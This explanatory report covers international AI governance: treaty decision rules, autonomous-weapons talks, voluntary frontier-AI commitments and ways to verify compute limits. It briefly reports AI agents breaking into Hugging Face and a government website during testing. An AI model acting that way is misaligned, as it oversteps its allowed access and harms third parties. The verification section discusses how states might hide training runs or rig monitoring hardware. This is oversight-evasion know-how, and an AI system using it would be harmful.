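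In practice the chair decides whether an objection blocks consensus. At the Cancún climate conference in 2010, the Mexican president of the conference adopted the outcome over Bolivia's objection, saying that consensus did not give one country a veto. At Doha in 2012, the Qatari president overrode Russia in much the same way. Russia retaliated six months later by joining Belarus and Ukraine in holding up the agenda of one of the convention's standing bodies for a whole two-week session, demanding a discussion of how the parties take decisions.

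That discussion is still going on. The parties failed to agree on it and other items at COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, as Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. Under the draft rules, an unfinished item automatically goes onto the next conference's agenda.

The Antalya conference made the news for failing to agree on a cover decision, a political summary that no treaty requires. The meeting ended more than 49 hours late without one, according to Al-Monitor's *Climate talks collapse in chaotic end to COP31* (2026). Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who chaired the negotiations, blamed "unbridgeable red lines", and his prime minister blamed difficult geopolitical times.

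Chatterjee and Kung blame the European Union. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and much of their account comes from unnamed sources. They say the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. It also wanted the text to include a roadmap for that transition, a voluntary initiative that Brazil had started at the previous conference. The EU said that 130 countries supported the roadmap. Chatterjee and Kung reply that the groups that did not support it had more than 100 members.

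The two counts cannot both be right, since the convention has fewer than 200 parties. Without a vote, nobody had to establish which side had the majority. Each side could also say that the other had broken the consensus, because the EU and its allies would not accept a text without the fossil fuel language and their opponents would not accept a text with it. Fossil fuels were probably not the whole explanation. *UN’s COP31 Climate Conference Fizzles Out as Global Policy Divides Deepen* (Berwyn, 2026) also lists climate finance and carbon capture as points of disagreement.

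The damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. The parties still adopted decisions on adaptation, technology and help for workers who lose jobs in the energy transition, and the duties in the Paris Agreement continued unchanged. But they failed to agree on their work programme for cutting emissions and on what national pledges should contain, which are closer to the treaty's purpose.

### Ways around an objection

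Governments also negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention by consensus, in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. By 1992 the draft was full of square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed on. The German chairman, Adolf von Wagner, stopped the line-by-line negotiation and presented a clean text with his own compromises. Several governments still had complaints, but none blocked the text from going to the UN General Assembly, which commended it without a vote that November. The Assembly can adopt a text by majority vote, so a government that blocked one in Geneva risked seeing it adopted in New York anyway. This happened to India with the nuclear test ban in 1996.

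The convention also has a way to break deadlock among its parties. If they cannot reach consensus on a matter of substance, the chair spends 24 hours trying to bring them together, after which a two-thirds majority is enough. Without that clause, Russia alone could have stopped the 2021 decision to suspend Syria's vote. Climate negotiators postponed agreeing on a voting rule and still don't have one.

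The biodiversity parties have no agreed rule for voting on substance either, and in 2022 the outcome depended on the chair. The Democratic Republic of the Congo said it could not support the Kunming-Montreal framework because it wanted a new fund for developing countries. The Chinese president of the meeting declared the framework adopted anyway, and a UN lawyer then advised that the Congolese delegate had not formally objected. Other African delegates protested loudly. Judging by Russia's reaction to Doha, a chair would be much less likely to try this with the United States.

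States can also move negotiations to another forum. In 1996, after the parties to a UN weapons convention had agreed to only modest limits on landmines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban elsewhere. They adopted a treaty in September 1997, and it entered into force in March 1999. The United States, Russia and China have not joined.

A state that loses a vote on a treaty text can still decline to ratify, so majority voting only lets the other states go ahead without it. That was worth doing for landmines, which many countries made and used. It would be worth less for frontier AI if the states with the leading developers stayed out.

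### The talks on autonomous weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, now take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW, 1980), which Canada bypassed in 1996. The CCW limits weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs through five protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus and have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, mostly in a group of government experts.

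The instructions to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts have become more definite over five years. The parties' December 2021 decision appears in the group's report (2022), and CCW's *Final report* (2025) cites their next decision, from 2023.

| Decision | What the parties asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| November 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
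| November 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Support for a treaty grew faster than the mandate did. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A United Nations (2026) transcript records that the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. That month more than 70 states said they were willing to start negotiating a binding instrument, according to *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one. By the review conference in Geneva that November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The three figures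 measure slightly different things, but the upward trend is clear.

The conference did not give the experts a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and the parties will then decide whether to make it binding.

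*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the majority's proposal shrank. Early in the week, most delegations backed talks on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. By Thursday evening, every operative part of that proposal was in square brackets. On Friday it became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still included the word "negotiate". Russia objected to that word and to "prohibitions and restrictions", which the UN Secretary-General had asked for when the conference opened (Global Issues, *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’*, 2026). By half past three, both had been removed. Russia's chief delegate had reportedly said he had no instructions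 to accept negotiations of any kind.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". He has a point, because the experts can now draft a whole instrument, whereas before they could only collect elements of one. But the mandate still requires consensus, so either Russia or the United States can block the draft and, later, agreement on its legal form.

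Negotiations that require consensus can still produce binding rules. In October 1995 the same convention's parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them in quantity. The US Defense Department had renounced such weapons a few weeks earlier. Neither Russia nor the United States has similarly renounced autonomous weapons.

### Framework first, protocols later

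Governments that cannot agree on detailed limits often start with a framework convention and leave the limits to later protocols. This lets governments join before they know exactly what the rules will require, and lets negotiators take up difficult subjects one at a time. But the protocols may come very late or not at all.

| Convention | Adopted | First later protocol | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer | March 1985 | Montreal, September 1987 | 2½ years |
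| Climate | May 1992 | Kyoto, December 1997 | 5½ years |
| Biodiversity | May 1992 | Cartagena, January 2000 | Nearly 8 years |
| Tobacco | May 2003 | Illicit trade, November 2012 | 9½ years |
| Cultural diversity | October 2005 | None yet | 21 years so far |

In two of these cases, the gap between convention and protocol understates how long binding rules take, because the protocols are narrow. The tobacco protocol covers only smuggling, which few governments defend, and the Cartagena Protocol covers only modified organisms, a small part of what threatens biodiversity.

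Deadlines seem to help. The conference that adopted the ozone convention also asked for talks on CFCs, with 1987 as the target. The climate parties set deadlines for both Kyoto and Paris and met them. The biodiversity parties missed the deadline for their first protocol by a year, after the grain exporters of the Miami Group refused the draft. It is hard to know how much deadlines help, because governments probably set them when they already expect to agree.

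In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (2024), Villalobos and Maas examine whether a framework convention would suit AI. They criticize most proposals for AI institutions for relying on loose analogies with existing bodies and neglecting treaty design. They prefer a framework convention to what they call the piecemeal approach, a separate treaty for each problem with no continuing system behind it, but warn that many earlier framework conventions proved ineffective. They therefore propose a hybrid with a wide scope that includes, from the start, specific duties and ways of carrying them out on issues where states already converge.

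Duties on which states already agree require little change in behaviour, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would probably point out, and such duties would not slow a race between developers. They could still make later rules possible. The duty to count emissions required little of governments in 1994, but nobody could have checked Kyoto's limits without the methods that grew out of it. The AI equivalent might be a common way to measure the compute used in large training runs, or a standard form for reporting serious incidents.

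Negotiators adopted the 1980 weapons convention together with three protocols containing specific rules. Each state had to accept at least two of the protocols on joining, so no government could ratify the general text alone and wait indefinitely for the rules.

### Singapore's proposal

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should explore all options, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also suggested AI may need an international institution for common technical standards, and cited the bodies that oversee telecommunications and nuclear energy. He thought it too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the United States and China and the money at stake. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment,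 clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave.

Balakrishnan raised this idea in a speech, without a draft, a timetable or a list of the states that would have to take part. He also wanted every state to have a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models, which points to a large UN negotiation like the one that ended badly in Antalya.

The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 26 April 1986 is the best argument for building an institution early. Exactly five months after the accident, governments adopted a treaty requiring states to notify others of such accidents, and it entered into force that October. They could move quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had written voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before, and could convene the drafters. The treaty also needed only three states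 to take effect. If a serious AI accident created a similar willingness to act, governments without such a body would first have to set one up.

The argument against starting with a weak framework is that it can take the place of stronger rules. A government that has ratified one can say it is already dealing with the problem and refer every proposal for firmer limits to the next conference. Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons have benefited from this for twelve years. The parties to the biodiversity convention have met regularly since 1994, with a competent secretariat and good reports, but have still not divided their global targets into national duties.

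Some of that risk comes from clauses that drafters can change at the start. They can write majority voting into the convention, as they did for chemical weapons, and let the parties update technical limits without ratifying again. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can tighten the controls on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every party. The chemical weapons parties agreed in November 2019 to add Novichok agents to their lists, and the change took effect in June 2020. That took just over six months, less time than the leading models needed to go from under 1 per cent to 100 on ARC-AGI-3. Governments with a lot to lose may refuse to join a treaty that others can tighten over their objections. The Montreal Protocol partly reduces that concern by limiting such votes to chemicals it already covers. Adding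 a new chemical requires an amendment, which each government is free not to ratify.

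## Have non-binding commitments constrained frontier AI developers so far?

Since 2021, governments have issued declarations on AI and collected promises from AI developers. Nearly all of these are non-binding, and they have changed what developers publish more than what they build. Laws in the European Union and California now put some pressure on developers, and these laws borrow from those promises.

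| Instrument | Who agreed to it | Main content | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation, 2021 | All UNESCO members | Ethical principles for governments | UNESCO helps governments assess their readiness for AI |
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | 16 companies | Testing, security and public reporting | None |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 states and the EU | Study the risks of frontier AI together | Further summits |
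| Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | G7 governments | Guidance for AI developers | Companies answer a questionnaire |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies in the end | Each publishes its own safety framework | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue, 2025 | UN General Assembly | Summarise the evidence; hold annual talks | Next session in May 2027 |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Leaders of 20 states and the European Commission | Testing, incident reporting, perhaps a new institution | Open to more leaders |
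| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | 9 states and 9 companies at first | Disclosure, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting | None fixed |
| Bridgetown summit, November 2026 | UN and Barbados as hosts | Start talks on a risk management framework | Requested within a year |

UNESCO's Recommendation has the widest membership. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a summary from a British-funded research programme, ranks it among the most effective instruments in theory because so many states adopted it. But as with the four treaties, wide membership has not made it strict. The Recommendation covers every kind of AI, from surveillance systems to tools that harm the environment, and sets no limits for the companies that train the largest models.

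The Bletchley Declaration, from a British summit in November 2023, is unusual because both the United States and China signed it. The signatories mainly agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and that they should study the risks together. Around the same time, Britain and the United States announced government institutes to test advanced models, and OpenAI and Anthropic later gave both institutes access to some models before release. Britain had started a forerunner of its institute months before the summit, so the declaration was at most part of the reason for these steps.

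The companies that signed on at Seoul in May 2024 made the strongest commitments. Each agreed to publish, by February 2025, the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, just as countries set their own pledges under the Paris Agreement.

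Under the Hiroshima process, which the G7 began in 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development publishes companies' own accounts of how they follow the code of conduct, but nobody checks these accounts. About 20 organisations reported in the first round, in 2025.

The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The article found very little in the participants' statements about which body could keep AI from threatening peace and security. Governments came closest to agreement on access to the technology. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), including every state gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes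 it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The co-chairs' summary was finished in September, and the second session, on 3–4 May 2027, is expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas, not rules.

### Three declarations in ten weeks

Diplomacy sped up in the autumn of 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, was signed by 22 leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. It asks companies to accept "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation" and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France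 did not sign.

France produced its own text seven weeks later. President Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The resulting text is known as both the Paris Call and the Paris Declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full wording, and how much anyone has promised depends on the verbs.

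| Who | Wording | What a signatory could do and still comply |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | "Commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks" | Choose how much detail to give, and when |
| Developers | Support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Decide that outside evaluation is not appropriate |
| Developers | "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations" | Build the mechanism and never use it |
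| Developers | "Acknowledge the risk" that people will strip safeguards from models | Carry on as before |
| Governments | "recognize the need" for clear legal responsibility for large-scale damage | Pass no law |
| Everyone | See value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with incidents | Explore the idea and drop it |

The shutdown promise is the most concrete, because it covers training and internal use, and an outsider could at least ask to see the mechanism. But the signatories did not say what should trigger a shutdown. They also commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds little in countries without such standards.

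The Dutch list has nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies the next day, including the Japanese firm Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. Two weeks later, Macron gave a higher total of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

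Stanciuc reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers are also missing from the Dutch list. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration cannot be enforced, and the signatories did not agree on any shared limits on risk. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the French presidency's version, presents the declaration as building on the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control, which makes it the latest in a series of voluntary texts that refer to one another.

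The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's own Call to Action instead concerns investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

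Two leaders at Bridgetown proposed making voluntary principles conditions of trade. Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to enter markets. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted sellers to have to give buyers a "kill switch" for the models they use. Trade limits helped bring the United States into the Chemical Weapons Convention, and access to the European market might similarly influence companies that ignore declarations. Neither leader has yet turned their proposal into a rule.

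### Scoring companies against their promises

Researchers have tried to measure whether companies kept the earlier promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour in its models, and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that companies published after Seoul against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

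| | White House commitments | Seoul frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers scored | Public evidence from 16 companies | The wording of 12 companies' frameworks |
| Highest score | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
| Lowest score | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |
| Middle of the group | Average 53% | Median 18% |
| A weak area | Protecting model weights, average 17% | Defining how much risk is acceptable, every company below 25% |

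The percentages in the two columns measure different things. Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had shown that it kept its promises, while Stelling and colleagues compared written policies with the standards of much older industries.

The White House scores are an imperfect measure of compliance. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, but a company that protects its weights well may have good reasons not to describe how. Some of those companies mostly use other firms' models and had few weights to protect. Apple signed in July 2024, so it had only five months to produce evidence. The scores can also overstate compliance, because a company can publish a policy and ignore it.

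Wang and colleagues also found that companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. This may be the selection problem again, if the companies already doing the most were the readiest to sign. The White House did not set up a way to monitor the original commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report within months of making a new commitment, partly so that outsiders can see what it changed.

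Stelling and colleagues found that most companies retain discretion over important decisions. Their frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development, and often do not specify who makes the final decision. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could allow the whole industry to lower its standards together. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some companies weakened earlier commitments when they revised their frameworks and did not clearly explain why.

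Stelling and colleagues use a demanding benchmark, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. It may be fairer to compare the companies with the best practices among them. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that copied the strongest practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median, so immature science alone does not explain the gap. However, they assessed the companies' documents rather than their conduct, and a company with a vague framework could still be careful in practice.

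The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents, with a panel of outside experts grading them in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, the highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues worked, presses companies to manage risk better, so neither is a neutral evaluator. But Wang and colleagues, who are university researchers, also found large gaps.

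### What the July 2026 breach showed

In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In September, OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing (Euronews, *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting*, 2026).

OpenAI had the highest score in the study of the White House commitments, though that evidence was from 2024 and earlier. Its good record of publishing evaluations evidently did not guarantee that it could contain its own systems. The incidents also fell outside the promises. The White House testing commitments were meant to make products safe before public release, but an agent with internet access can do damage while its developer is still testing it. The Paris Declaration partly closes this gap by applying the shutdown promise to training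 and internal use.

The voluntary instruments are also weak on reporting, because they set no deadline or standard format for telling governments about a breach. Four months after the July breach, the signatories in Paris agreed only that it was worth exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments had nearly finished a binding notification treaty four months after Chernobyl, though that was a far worse accident. Incident reporting would be an obvious subject for a first binding rule on frontier AI.

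The response in Washington was another voluntary accord, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The executives included the heads of Google and Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, whose companies are all missing from the Paris list, as well as leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee in each company to review the auditors' findings.

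Outside audits would improve on the Seoul frameworks if the results reached the public or a regulator, but the accord as reported does not require that. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had already promised them. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, saw the accord as a balance between regulation and room to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much and cited the hacking incidents. The signatories themselves wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time. On the same day, Trump promised that his government would not limit the development of AI.

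### When one company slows down alone

Some developers have held back without any agreement. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the White House meeting, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model.

Anthropic went further. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

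Anthropic's pause in training is probably one of the costliest steps any company has taken voluntarily, and it shows that a developer can slow down without a treaty. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Competitors can keep training, and Anthropic's own smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic's position resembles Barrett's example of a state that cuts emissions alone, at a loss. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, and it would not capture the effect of competitors following Anthropic's example. They are not obliged to do so, and Anthropic can resume training whenever it likes.

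### The case for soft law

Abbott and Snidal's account of soft law explains well why governments keep making these commitments even though they restrain so little. Soft commitments are easier to negotiate and leave governments more freedom. They also suit subjects that nobody yet understands well, because states can try a rule, learn from it and revise it. Some soft rules later become binding, although Abbott and Snidal think they can be useful even if they don't. K4DD similarly argues that non-binding AI instruments are quicker to adopt and easier to join and adapt.

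The record supports the claim about speed. The Seoul commitments came six months after Bletchley and gave companies nine months to publish frameworks, far less time than most of the treaties in the four cases needed to produce a duty that outsiders could check. There has also been some learning. No developer had a published framework before 2023, and outsiders can now compare twelve. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

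Soft law's best result may be its conversion into statute, and the EU and California offer two tests.

The voluntary promises supplied some of the content of the EU's AI law but did not create it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and legislators had agreed its rules for general-purpose models by December 2023, five months before Seoul. Developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria. The companies had already worked out what such a document looks like through their voluntary promises. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models.

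California's law, SB 53, follows the voluntary model more closely. It requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models they use only internally, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. Legislators probably found it easier to require publication because the leading companies were already doing it, and Anthropic supported the bill. The law seems to fit Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's description of rules that require little more than existing behaviour.

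California's approach also has a weakness, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what would legally count as a violation, and a framework full of "may consider" would be hard to violate. Governments in the biodiversity convention face the same incentive when they assess themselves against targets they chose. The EU's criteria reduce the problem, because the AI Office can object when a framework is weak as well as when a company breaks it.

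Even so, neither law would exist in its present form without the voluntary frameworks. In about two years, promises that required little of companies became legal duties backed by fines. This happened where legislatures were already willing to act, but it has not happened in Congress or between countries, and a declaration gains no force unless a legislature takes it up.

### The binding convention that leaves out the laboratory

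One binding international treaty on AI already exists, but it constrains frontier developers less than California's law does. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The signatories include the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and the United States, which signed under President Biden.

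The parties must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must adopt measures on transparency, accountability, equality and privacy, assess the risks of AI systems, and give people whose rights are violated a way to seek a remedy. The convention requires each government to report to its conference of the parties and to set up independent oversight at home. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, the convention is high in obligation and low in precision.

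Those duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, which include nearly all frontier developers most of the time, each government declares when it signs or ratifies whether it will apply the convention's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures" towards the same end. A government that chooses the second option could rely on its existing laws if it can argue that they are enough, and it may change its declaration at any time.

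The convention also excludes several of the activities that matter most for frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to systems that protect national security. Research and development on systems "not yet made available for use" is exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which an agent hacks a government website might therefore be covered, but an ordinary training run, however large, probably would not be.

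The convention enters into force about three months after the fifth signatory ratifies it, provided at least three of the five are members of the Council of Europe. That requirement is far easier to meet than the nuclear test ban's, yet the convention was still not in force in mid-2026, almost two years after the signing ceremony.

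## Could compliance with a frontier AI agreement be verified?

Inspectors could start checking some rules on frontier AI now, mainly by counting the chips in data centres that governments declare. Finding hidden data centres or proving what a chip has computed would be harder. Rules about how companies test and use their own models would be even harder to check, because most of the evidence is in the companies' own records.

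| Rule | What a violation would leave behind |
|---|---|
| No training run above a set size | Thousands of chips running for weeks or months, purchase records, power bills, staff who know |
| Safety tests before release | Missing or altered test records, or a released model that differs from the tested one |
| Limits on how a company uses its models internally | Logs of what the models did, which the company holds |
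| A halt to frontier development | Chips still drawing power, or researchers still looking for better training methods |

A halt that governments would accept would probably stop AI training but let companies keep running AI services for paying customers. Both kinds of work use the same chips, so inspectors would have to tell them apart. A complete shutdown would be easier to check, since a power meter can show that a data centre is switched off. A ban on research would be harder to check than a halt, because a small team can try out new methods on relatively few chips. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), publishing ways to check such a ban could also help people evade it.

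### How many chips a banned run needs

Most proposals for limiting AI training measure it by the number of arithmetic operations performed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Four would ban any training run above a fixed limit, which is 10²⁴ operations in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two.

Researchers often measure computing power in units of the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022 that can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training seldom keeps chips fully busy. If each chip runs at 40 per cent of that speed, it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, and a training run of 10²⁷ operations takes 29 million chip-days. Each chip draws about a kilowatt, including its share of the surrounding equipment.

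| Limit (operations) | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Power | Time with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 290 megawatts | 8 years |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 3 megawatts | 29 days |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | 3 days |

Nvidia's newer B200 is about two and a half times as fast, so roughly 115,000 of them could reach the highest limit in 100 days.

A government that wanted to secretly train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations would first have to obtain the chips unnoticed. If it put them in one place, it would need about as much electricity as a small city. It could instead spread them over 30 or more sites of under 10 megawatts each, but the sites would have to exchange data constantly, and each would need builders, engineers and a power supply. Using fewer chips for longer would help little, since training on 10,000 chips would take eight years and the model would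 be long out of date.

The strictest limit is much easier to break. About 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container, and they could perform 10²⁴ operations in under ten months.

### Finding the chips

A register could track each new chip from the factory to a known building. Few companies would have to cooperate, because TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could track production with today's methods and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

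The register would miss chips that companies have already sold. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15 per cent of them, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for, more than three times the number needed for the 10²⁷ run.

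Governments would therefore have to declare their existing data centres. Inspectors could then visit, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think this is possible immediately if governments grant access. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites may be able to train one model together. In future, a chip might also prove its location remotely by answering messages from servers around the world, because the reply time limits how far the chip can be from each server. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could fake the location.

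Satellites can find large sites without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that few buildings of that size have. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four below that. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment resembles that of a supermarket or hospital.

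Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres draw steady power, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Inspectors would also depend on the utility for the records, and a cheating government could probably control the utility. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis of public images and that intelligence agencies may do better.

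### Checking what the chips do

It may be easier to cheat in a declared data centre, by training a banned model on chips that supposedly serve customers. Inspectors could look for this with compute accounting. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the company lists its jobs and inspectors confirm that they used 6.9 million, the missing 300,000 could supply about 4 × 10²³ operations. That is less than half the strictest proposed limit, but three months of the same gap would exceed it.

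Inspectors could confirm a listed training job by re-running part of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training. The inspectors would pick an interval at random, start from the copy saved at its beginning, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether the result matched the copy saved at its end. They would need a computer that both sides trusted not to leak the developer's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to provide. A dishonest developer might also design code and data that pass the partial check while hiding the real purpose of the training.

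Equipment attached to the chips could reduce the need for re-running. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a separate processor in a tamper-resistant case beside each AI chip. The processor could record what the chip does or block work that the rules forbid, and it would disable the chip if someone tried to open the case. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

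Rival governments would also have to believe that nobody had built a secret weakness into the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing it jointly, or fitting it with two processors from opposing blocs that lock it if their outputs disagree. Testers would take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a government had rigged 1,000 devices, testers would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. The chance would be only about 10 per cent with 100 rigged devices, but they would be almost certain to catch one if the government had rigged the 290,000 needed for a very large run.

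Scher and Thiergart also propose a simpler restriction. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text a finished model writes for customers, but not the much larger volume of data chips exchange when training a model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

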